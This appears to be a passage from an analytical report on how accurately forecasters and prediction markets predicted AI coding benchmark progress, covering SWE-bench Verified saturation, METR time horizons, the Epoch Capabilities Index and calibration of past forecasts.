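This is less than even the Manifold trader's lower figure of 3%, and far less than the 16% of tasks in which OpenAI found serious faults. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests can reject a good solution, but a forecaster of the record score needs to know how often the best system will pass those tasks anyway. Anyone who took Epoch AI's 5% to 10% as the share of impossible tasks would have ruled out scores above 95%.

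The remaining failures also differ from earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88% of the tasks that take an engineer less than 15 minutes, but only 40% of those that take one to four hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 18 tasks, all of which would take less than an hour. If difficulty were still the main obstacle, the longest tasks should cause the most failures. Either faulty tests or memorization would explain the new pattern, since easy tasks can have faulty tests too, and a model that remembers a fix can reproduce it as easily for a long task as for a short one.

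The highest score a capable programmer could get without having seen the fixes is unknown. It could be well below 97%, and the published scores don't show whether models solved the faulty tasks through skill or memory.

#### The end of reporting

The record may not rise much further, even if later models could beat it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, covers three other SWE-bench benchmarks but not SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, from November, also omits it from the results for Claude Fable 5.2. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are saturated, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed". As with APPS, forecasting the next record now depends largely on predicting whether anyone will run the test.

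## What forecasters predicted for 2026

At the start of 2026, the record on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, lower than most forecasters had expected. A few people continued to forecast the benchmark, but the AI 2026 survey, which followed the AI 2025 survey, switched to measures with no maximum score.

### The last forecasts for SWE-bench Verified

On 30 December 2025, *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gave an 85% chance that an AI system would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026.

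At the 2025 pace, the record would have reached 90% only just in time. It had risen by 0.95 on the logit scale in 11 months, and going from 80.9% to 90% takes another 0.75, or nearly nine months at that pace. Claude Opus 4.5 set the record in late November, so the trend would have reached 90% in mid-August. Someone extending the trend would have put the chance not far above even, so forecasting an 85% chance was confident. Claude Mythos Preview passed 90% in April with a score of 93.9%, almost five months before the deadline.

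Manifold's market *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* had only eight traders, who gave 2026 an 82% chance and 2027 a 7% chance. Claude Fable 5's 95.0% in June makes 2026 the likely answer, because the market's rules allow unlimited computing power, accept any credible source and don't mention contamination. The 82% is undated, so traders may have been reacting to that score rather than predicting it.

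SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, could have become the new target for forecasts. Neither Ren and Khoja nor Cotra, whose forecasts for 2026 were more detailed, gave a number for it. Its highest achievable score was also uncertain. It could be as low as 70%, based on OpenAI's estimate of how many tasks are broken, or far higher if models can pass those tasks anyway, as they often did on SWE-bench Verified.

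### Measures with no fixed top

METR measures models by task length instead of percentage scores. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others at METR (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

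A time horizon can grow from an hour to a week to a year, so forecasters don't have to guess where the scale ends. A steady doubling trend is also easier to extrapolate than an S-shaped curve.

The supply of tasks does run out, though. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR's early 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks, removed flawed ones, and showed faster progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024.

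The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids a fixed maximum in another way. It combined results from 37 benchmarks into a single score in January 2026, and Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum scores on the old ones. An ECI point has no everyday meaning, but a forecast of the index can be converted into forecasts of scores on particular benchmarks. Cotra calculated that an ECI of 169 would correspond to about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath.

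A third approach is to use one method to create tasks of any size. In a podcast from Epoch AI, the engineer Tom Adamczewski described MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR. The model gets a program's documentation and a working copy to experiment with, but not the source code, and must write a program that behaves identically. The original programs can be anywhere from ten lines to millions of lines long. Models had already saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out. They had rewritten one program of about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guessed would take an unassisted engineer several weeks. He had meant the benchmark to be very hard, and he concluded that people can underestimate progress even when they try to allow for it.

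### The AI 2026 survey

The survey closed on 25 January 2026. The AI Futures Project, which ran it with AI Digest, asked about the developments it thought most important to track: benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift (how much AI speeds up people's work).

The software engineering question in the 2025 survey was about the best score on SWE-bench Verified. In 2026, the "Software Engineering" question was about how quickly METR's time horizon would double, and the "General Capabilities" question was about the highest ECI score. Respondents no longer had to estimate how many of SWE-bench Verified's 500 bug-fixing tasks had faulty tests.

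Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* sets out the rules for the first question. The organisers take the models that each set a record on release, during the 12 months up to the latest record. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. The doubling time is then

doubling time = ln 2 / slope

The answer depends on the whole year, not only the final record. Suppose one model has a horizon of 5 hours, another reaches 6 hours nine months later, and a third reaches 20 hours three months after that. The horizon has quadrupled in a year, which suggests a doubling every six months, but the fitted line gives 7.4 months because the horizon grew so little in the first nine months. Fitting a line makes the result less sensitive to one lucky measurement. It also makes the question harder to answer. One trader who expected a horizon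 of 19 to 24 hours had to ask the others what doubling time that implied.

As in 2025, a system may not spend more on computing than a human would earn for the same work. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks that would cost $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000 in wages, and a system solves six of them. Under the rules, the limit starts with the total cost of the six cheapest tasks, $2,100. Each of the four unsolved tasks adds $600, the highest of those six costs, so the system may spend up to $4,500. No one could apply the rule unless the developer published its computing costs.

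The market had 63 traders. Some time after Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, they put the chance of a doubling time under four months at about 53%, with a median of about 3.9 months. Their view had probably shifted since January. Before the survey closed, one trader offered to buy "under three months" at 7%, and the price was later 18%.

METR's 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is very close to the traders' median, but METR had changed its tasks again. The survey will use the new set only if it is a clear successor to the old one and its tasks are about as difficult as old tasks of the same length. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has to decide whether the new set qualifies.

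Traders were about as accurate on the index. Two sets of prices survive from Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* The median was about 172 when the market had 24 traders and about 174 when it had 28, and the record in early December was 174. Both sets are undated, but they must be fairly early, because traders still saw a 10% to 17% chance of a final score below 165.

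### Cotra's forecasts

On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who had come third in the AI 2025 survey, published her forecasts for the end of the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She thought her 2025 forecasts had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. She had expected leading AI companies to earn about $17 billion a year by December 2025, but the actual figure was $30.5 billion.

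She still predicted that progress would continue at about the same pace in 2026. The highest ECI score so far was 154, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the record had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Her median forecast was 169, close to the 169.5 that the trend implied.

Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, slightly above the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at 4 hours and 49 minutes, and the long-run rate of a little less than two doublings a year would bring that to just under 20 hours. She went higher because recent progress might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours, roughly what a doubling every seven months would give. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours, though she doubted that METR could measure a horizon that long.

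#### The index

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it came out on 9 November. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, which matched Cotra's median forecast.

Her forecast was therefore 5 points too low with seven weeks of the year left. The index had gained 20 points instead of 15, putting it about four months ahead of the trend she had used. Epoch AI changed its calculation method that autumn, but the change can't account for the error because it moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average.

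#### The time horizon

Cotra abandoned her time-horizon forecast within two months. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Her new guess for the horizon was over 100 hours, assuming it could be measured.

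The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and for many of the long tasks it had estimated the human time instead of measuring it. Cotra gave more weight to the results on those 19 tasks. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably.

Cotra also had a more general reason to expect very long horizons. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide between people because each step depends on the last, but a project that would take one person six months usually breaks into pieces of a few weeks. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage a large project by handing out the pieces to other agents, and the measured horizon could rise sharply. Cotra didn't think this would fully work, since dividing up a project well can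 take months and people work better when they understand the whole.

By November, Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, using new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In January, Cotra had forecast the longest horizon METR would report, and she had expected METR to need new tasks. Judged against the 27-hour result, that forecast was only 3 hours too low, and her revised forecast was much less accurate.

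But a 27-hour horizon on the new tasks probably differs from a 27-hour horizon on the old ones. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in late 2025, so a year of growth at that rate would give about 50 hours, nearly twice what METR reported. Either the doubling time was longer than 3.6 months for part of the year, or the new tasks produce shorter horizons for the same model. If the new tasks explain the gap, the best models had passed 40 hours on the old scale. The January median would then be about one doubling too low, and the March guess about one doubling too high.

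The human times add more uncertainty. METR's original analysis treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the calculation to allow for errors in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If the same correction applied, the 27-hour horizon would be about 35 to 40 hours. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people could more than double or halve the horizon.

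Asking for a doubling time in the survey, rather than a number of hours, was a good choice because the evidence is precise enough to distinguish a doubling every four months from one every seven, but not a forecast of 24 hours from one of 40.

In August, Cotra still considered the January forecast clearly too low. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she reviewed ten other predictions, about games, event planning, video and mathematics, and estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She cautioned that she had picked tasks that are easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

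#### What the new measures leave out

The 27-hour figure applies only to work that can be checked. Models did much worse when METR gave them tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he derived from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is to be expected, because real work is messier than a benchmark task. Epoch AI also found a gap between ECI scores and performance on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested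 six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

These results are a good reason not to take a 27-hour horizon to mean that a model can replace an engineer for three days. Cotra and the traders were predicting the published measures, so the results don't make their forecasts less accurate.

### Did forecasters correct in the right direction?

Predicting slower progress in 2026 would have been wrong on every coding measure with a result so far, though reasonable for a forecaster who had overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores in 2025. Cotra did better by forecasting progress on or slightly above the trend, but her forecast for the index was still too low.

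Time-horizon forecasts are easiest to compare as doubling times. The table converts Cotra's forecasts by assuming one year of growth from a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes.

| Forecast or result | Made in | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 20th percentile (15 hours) | January 2026 | 7.3 months |
| Cotra, median (24 hours) | January 2026 | 5.2 months |
| Cotra, 80th percentile (about 40 hours) | January 2026 | 3.9 months |
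| Cotra, revised guess (over 100 hours) | March 2026 | under 2.8 months |
| Lifland, estimate of the current rate | Early 2026 | 4.5 months |
| Kokotajlo, estimate of the current rate | Early 2026 | 4 months |
| Manifold traders, median | After February 2026 | about 3.9 months |
| LEAP experts, median | April to May 2026 | about 7 months |
| METR's measurement | November 2026 | 3.6 months |

Lifland and his AI 2027 co-author Daniel Kokotajlo had previously estimated 5.5 months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change to METR's revised tasks, results from new models such as Opus 4.6, and further analysis of the older data. Both forecasters revised their estimates in the right direction, but not quite far enough.

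The LEAP experts' figure comes from a different question, about the horizon at an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and members of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which passed the public's forecast and almost reached the other two with more than seven months left in the year.

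The panellists could have anticipated some of this. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview and its jump on SWE-bench Verified two weeks before the survey opened, but METR had not yet published a time horizon for the model. A forecaster who started from the official record of 1.5 hours was using an out-of-date number, as some respondents to the AI 2025 survey had done. This time the old starting point made the forecasts too low.

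The experts also expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, as they had for LiveCodeBench Pro. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. That allows about three years to go from 3.4 hours to eight, which is little more than one doubling, when a doubling had recently taken about four months. Superforecasters gave 2028, which is still slow compared with the recent pace.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast the most. In February it had postponed the later dates in the AI 2027 scenario because progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario had predicted. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. They relied on METR's estimate that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though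 METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. That range makes the five-month lead very uncertain. But the February revision assumed that the slower pace of 2025 would continue, and progress on the coding measures sped up instead.

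## The forecasts side by side: direction of error and width of intervals

Of the 21 forecasts that can be checked against a result, ten underestimated progress and eleven overestimated it. Most forecasters overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores for 2025, but forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low so far.

### Every forecast with a result

In the table, "too low" means that AI did better than the median forecast, so a predicted date that turned out too late also counts as too low. The time ahead runs from when the forecast was made to its target date or, if the forecast was of a date, to the median predicted date.

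Seven rows concern the best SWE-bench Verified score of 2025. Harvard's student group answered this question in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025). The public copy of the question on Metaculus had a much lower median, 79.8%, when only five people had answered. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* covered the same result, and 17 people traded in a second Manifold market on the year's top score. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made the forecasts from fitted curves, and the forecast date for reaching 75% comes from Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024). The medians and intervals for Manifold assume probability is spread evenly within each range of answers.

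| Forecast | Made | Time ahead | Median | 50% interval | Result | Forecast was | Result inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, quicksort | 2016 | 10 years | 2026 | – | 2021 to 2024 | Too low | – |
| AI Impacts, quicksort | 2022 | 3 years | 2025 | – | 2021 to 2024 | Too low | – |
| AI Impacts, quicksort | 2023 | 2 years | 2025 | about 2023 to 2028 | 2021 to 2024 | Too low | Unclear |
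| Metaculus, APPS introductory, 2022 | Late 2022 | Up to 4 months | 11.9% | 6.5% to 19.5% | 7.1% | Too high | Yes |
| Metaculus, APPS introductory, 2023 | 2022 to 2023 | Up to 16 months | 42.5% | 32.9% to 54.6% | 54.5% | Too low | Yes |
| Metaculus, full SWE-bench, 2024 | 2024 | Near closing | 30.9% | 29.4% to 34.8% | 29.4% | Too high | No |
| AI 2025 survey, Verified | Winter 2024–25 | 11 to 13 months | 88% | – | 80.9% | Too high | – |
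| Harvard group, Verified | February 2025 | 10 months | 94.2% | 90.5% to 96.9% | 80.9% | Too high | No |
| Metaculus, Verified, 5 forecasters | Undated | – | 79.8% | 74.5% to 85.4% | 80.9% | Too low | Yes |
| Manifold, Verified, 17 traders | Undated | – | about 87% | about 80% to 92% | 80.9% | Too high | Yes |
| Manifold, Verified, 51 traders | October 2025 | Near closing | about 83% | about 78% to 87% | 80.9% | Too high | Yes |
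| Metaculus, Verified, last estimate | – | Near closing | 81.8% | – | 80.9% | Too high | – |
| Pimpale and colleagues, best systems | February 2025 | 10 months | 87% | – | 80.9% | Too high | – |
| Pimpale and colleagues, simple scaffold | February 2025 | 10 months | 54% | – | 74% to 77% | Too low | – |
| AI Futures Project, AI 2027 | April 2025 | 5 months | 85% | – | about 75% | Too high | – |
| Metaculus, 75% on Verified | February 2025 | 5 months | July 2025 | February 2025 to September 2026 | May 2025 | Too low | Yes |
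| Metaculus, 90% on Verified | February 2025 | 7 months | September 2025 | March 2025 to July 2026 | April 2026 | Too high | Yes |
| Pimpale and colleagues, 90%, best systems | February 2025 | 13 months | March 2026 | – | April 2026 | Too high | – |
| Pimpale and colleagues, 90%, simple scaffold | February 2025 | 35 months | January 2028 | – | By September 2026 | Too low | – |
| Manifold, 95% on Verified, 5 traders | Undated | – | Early 2027 | mid-2026 to end of 2028 | June 2026 | Too low | Unclear |
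| Forecasting Research Institute, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Late 2025 | 12 months | 14% | – | at least 33% | Too low | – |

The forecast that a simple scaffold would reach 90% in January 2028 missed by at least 16 months, judging by Vals AI's results with mini-SWE-agent. When it had five traders, the market on when a system would reach 95% put the chance of 2026 at only 41%, compared with the later 82% on Manifold.

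The table leaves out questions that are still open, such as the one about 80% of the APPS competition problems, and markets that did not specify a version of SWE-bench. It also leaves out single probabilities, which have no median, and the 2026 forecasts of time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which are broader measures than a coding benchmark.

### How many were too low, and how many intervals held

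Nine of the forecasts have a 50% interval that can be clearly checked against the result. Seven of those intervals contained the result, compared with the four or five expected on average if the forecasts were calibrated.

Several of those hits were easy because the forecasts were made near a deadline, when the record could hardly change. The last median on Barnett's Metaculus question about MATH, the set of competition mathematics problems, was 95.0%, with an interval from 92.9% to 97.1%, and the result was 94.8%. It is fairer to leave out the three forecasts that people could still revise near closing. The APPS medians are also final readings, but they stay in the count because neither had moved to the score that settled its question, even though both scores were public before the year ended.

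Counting each outcome once removes seven more forecasts. This keeps the earliest survey for quicksort, the survey with 378 answers for the 2025 score, and the Metaculus crowd forecast for 90% on Verified.

| Forecasts counted | Too low | Too high | Inside the 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 10 | 11 | 7 of 9 |
| Without the three near closing | 10 | 8 | 6 of 7 |
| One per outcome as well | 7 | 4 | 4 of 4 |

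A seven-to-four split between the two directions of error could easily be due to chance. In 11 coin tosses, one side comes up at least seven times in 55% of trials. At least ten of the 11 forecasts would have to miss in the same direction for the imbalance to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Even that calculation assumes 11 independent outcomes, but they involve only four benchmarks or tasks. Seven of them track the rise in scores on SWE-bench Verified, and one strong model can settle several at once. The count also depends on which score is treated as official. If Metaculus had accepted the result for code-davinci-002 on APPS in 2022, the count would have been eight against three.

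The four intervals that contained the result are no better evidence of calibration. A calibrated forecaster would get all four right about 6% of the time, so the intervals may have been too wide. The two date intervals were both well over a year wide, but the two APPS results only just fell inside theirs.

### Why some were too low and others too high

The larger misses follow a rough pattern. Forecasts were too low for APPS in 2023, too high for SWE-bench Verified in 2025, and too low again for hard contest problems. The AI 2025 survey helps test explanations for this pattern because its respondents also forecast other benchmarks. The table gives each error on the logit scale, where a positive number means the forecast was too low.

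| Benchmark and forecast | Record at the start | Median | Result | Error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), expert panel | 7% | 14% | 33% | +1.1 |
| APPS, 2022, Metaculus | 7.1% | 11.9% | 7.1% | −0.6 |
| APPS, 2023, Metaculus | 7.1% | 42.5% | 54.5% | +0.5 |
| FrontierMath, AI 2025 survey | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |
| OSWorld, AI 2025 survey | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.6 |
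| Cybench, AI 2025 survey | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, AI 2025 survey | 62.2% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Harvard group | 64.6% | 94.2% | 80.9% | −1.3 |

#### Anchoring on the last score

Staying too close to the current record could explain why forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro were too low, since the experts expected the best model to solve about one more problem in a year. It doesn't explain the low forecast for APPS in 2023, because the crowd already expected a large rise of 35 points from the official record, and the actual rise was 47. It also doesn't explain SWE-bench Verified, where the forecasts were too high.

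An outdated starting score can cause a similar error even if people judge the pace of progress well. The AI 2025 survey listed the record on Cybench, the cybersecurity test, as 35%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Adding the median respondent's expected gain of 27 points to the correct record gives 72%, which would have halved the error.

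#### The steep part of the curve

The 2023 error on APPS was 12 points, compared with 7 for the AI 2025 survey on SWE-bench Verified, but the two errors are about the same size on the logit scale. The APPS error looks larger because it fell in the steep middle of the S-curve, where the same logit error produces a larger error in points.

The starting score also limits how wrong a forecast can be in each direction. A record score can't fall, so a forecast can't be too high by more than the gain it predicted. The experts' 14% for LiveCodeBench Pro could have been at most 7 points too high, but up to 86 points too low. The survey's 88% for SWE-bench Verified could have been up to about 26 points too high, but at most 12 points too low. Large misses will therefore tend to be underestimates on new benchmarks and overestimates on old ones, even if forecasters have no bias.

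That accounts for much of the pattern, but it doesn't determine how often a median should be too low. APPS in 2022 is an exception, because the record was 7.1% and the crowd's forecast was still too high. The forecast of when a system would reach 75% on SWE-bench Verified is another, because the record was already above 60% and the median date was still too late.

#### Who answered

Respondents to the AI 2025 survey expected very capable AI soon. The Harvard students probably did too, since they belonged to an AI safety group. The expert panel was broader, and its forecast was too low. Staff at the AI Futures Project were also bullish. Jonas Vollmer overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen expected too much progress on RE-Bench, their worst question.

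But bullishness can't be the whole explanation, because the survey was too low on Cybench and OSWorld. Pimpale and colleagues' curve, which doesn't depend on beliefs about the future of AI, was also almost as high as the survey on SWE-bench Verified. Bullish beliefs may have raised the Harvard group's forecast to 94.2%, but extending the trend would have given close to 88% without them.

#### Laboratories training towards a benchmark

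If companies work hard on a benchmark, its scores should rise faster than general ability, and forecasts that overlook this should be too low. Some survey respondents took this into account for SWE-bench Verified, and the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI found that many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a hacking test, because such scores would attract scrutiny, but the best reported score rose by 47 points.

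A benchmark's record can stall when companies ignore it. The official APPS record didn't move in the second half of 2022, while general models improved quickly. The amount of attention developers give a benchmark can therefore make a forecast too high or too low.

#### Ceilings

Pimpale and colleagues assumed that a perfect system would score 100% on SWE-bench Verified. A lower ceiling would have reduced their forecast of 87%, but for the wrong reason, since later models reached 96% or 97%. Ceiling estimates that were too low probably did more harm to forecasts of the last few points.

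Forecasters may know little about a benchmark's maximum score. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues used a maximum of 1.67, the survey's organisers gave around 2.0, and Epoch AI's reviewer calculated 1.82 from the limits for each task. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, apparently because they hadn't considered a limit.

### Intervals compared with yearly changes

Scores on these benchmarks can change a lot in a year. The official APPS record rose by 47 points between the 2022 and 2023 results, full SWE-bench by 27 points in the 14 months to December 2024, and SWE-bench Verified by 19 points in 2025. The 50% intervals made well before a deadline were between 6 and 22 points wide.

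An interval narrower than the change can still contain the result if the forecaster predicts part of the change and moves the whole interval. For 2023, the APPS crowd's interval was less than half as wide as the rise in the record, but the result fell just inside it because the crowd had moved its centre up by 35 points.

The Harvard students misjudged the centre of their forecast rather than the width of their interval. They expected a gain of 2.2 logits from the record of 64.6%, and the actual gain was 0.8. Their interval was only 6.5 points wide, but on the logit scale its width was 1.2, the same as that of the APPS crowd's 13-point interval for 2022 and greater than that of the crowd's interval for 2023 (0.9).

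The errors themselves give a rough idea of how wide an interval should be. For the ten score forecasts in the table that weren't made near closing, the typical error (the median, ignoring its direction) was about 0.6 logits. A 50% interval should therefore reach about 0.6 on each side of the best guess:

| Best guess | 50% interval |
|---|---|
| 14% | 8% to 23% |
| 50% | 35% to 65% |
| 88% | 80% to 93% |

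That is a total width of 1.2. The actual intervals were 0.7 to 1.2 wide, so they were about right or slightly narrow. The estimate is based on ten errors, six of them from SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, so it could easily be off by half.

Individual respondents to the AI 2025 survey gave 80% intervals of reasonable width for benchmarks, but not for the combined revenue of three AI companies. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the intervals contained the result, compared with only 58% for revenue. Revenue, which has no maximum, grew almost fivefold in a year.

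### MATH, MMLU and QuALITY

The best-known forecasting failure on an AI benchmark was in mathematics. In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, whose group had released the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

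The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The crowd expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the crowd expected 57.1% and the best model scored about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the crowd's distributions. The error on MATH was 1.9 logits, larger than any in the table of coding forecasts.

Google's Minerva model raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50% in a paper published on the question's resolution date. If the paper had come out a day later, the crowd might have looked too optimistic, as the Metaculus crowd did on APPS that year.

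#### Did the website make the forecasts too narrow?

Some forecasters complained that Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, wrote in his notes at the time that the maximum spread was too low. This limit could explain why a result fell in the far tail of the forecasts, even if the forecasters were privately much less certain than their entries implied.

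The complaint is stronger for MMLU than for MATH. Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result if he had been free to choose its width. He was about 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

A separate forecast supports Steinhardt's view. He paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict MATH scores for 2026 using a tool without the limit in the crowd's interface. The score reached in June 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. The interface made the crowd look worse, but most of the error on MATH arose because forecasters didn't imagine such a jump.

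#### After the surprise

Forecasts made after Minerva were much better. In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own predictions for the following June. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well or slightly better. Hypermind's crowd got MATH within its range but missed badly on MMLU again. Its July median forecast for 2023 was 72.5%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

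The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, asked 169 experts and superforecasters about the same benchmarks and about QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension on long texts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on the outcome that occurred:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
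| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the first three rows show the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, the results were between the experts' 56th and 79th percentiles, so the experts mildly underestimated them. The same results were between the superforecasters' 80th and 93rd percentiles, so all three would have been above the top of the superforecasters' 50% interval.

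Across all 38 questions resolved so far, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Neither beat a simple program that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the institute found no evidence that the median beat the program either. The comparison slightly favors the program, because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly.

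### Earlier Metaculus questions about AI

There are few coding forecasts, so a larger set of AI forecasts gives a better idea of what to expect. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had been settled by June 2023.

Across all the forecasts, he found no bias in either direction, but the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The forecasts were only slightly better than chance, despite prize money. He found no link between accuracy and the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100.

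Thirty-two of the questions were about benchmarks, mostly in image recognition and language. The result fell inside the crowd's 50% interval on only 10 of them (31%). It was above the interval on 15, meaning faster progress than expected, and below it on seven. These questions closed between four months and almost two years before their results, so the crowd had to forecast without seeing the final record.

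Some intervals were very narrow. On COCO, an object-detection benchmark, the crowd's 50% interval for June 2021 ran from 57.3 to 57.6, so forecasters expected almost no change in four months. A paper beat the record about a month after the question closed, and the result was 58.7. The same thing happened on PASCAL-Context, another image benchmark, where forecasts had drifted towards the current record as months passed without news. This is much clearer evidence of anchoring than any of the coding forecasts.

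WikiSQL, in which a model turns an English question into a database query, was the closest in the set to a coding benchmark. The crowd's median forecast for February 2023 was 91.6%, with an interval from 90.5% to 92.7%. The result was 87.8%, the same as in June 2021, because no new score had counted since then. As with APPS, the crowd wrongly forecast steady progress on a benchmark where few people were still trying to improve the score.

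### Did coding forecasts do better?

Coding forecasts had better coverage than the Metaculus benchmark questions, with seven of nine results inside the 50% interval compared with 10 of 32. None missed by as much as the forecast for MATH in 2022. Part of the advantage comes from timing, because most of the coding forecasts date from after 2022, when people had already seen Minerva and GPT-4, and two of the nine intervals come from shortly before the deadline.

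The AI 2025 survey offers a fairer comparison because the same people forecast every benchmark at the same time. Their error on SWE-bench Verified was 0.6 logits, about the same as on OSWorld, smaller than on Cybench, and larger than on FrontierMath. By that measure, coding was about as hard to forecast as other skills.
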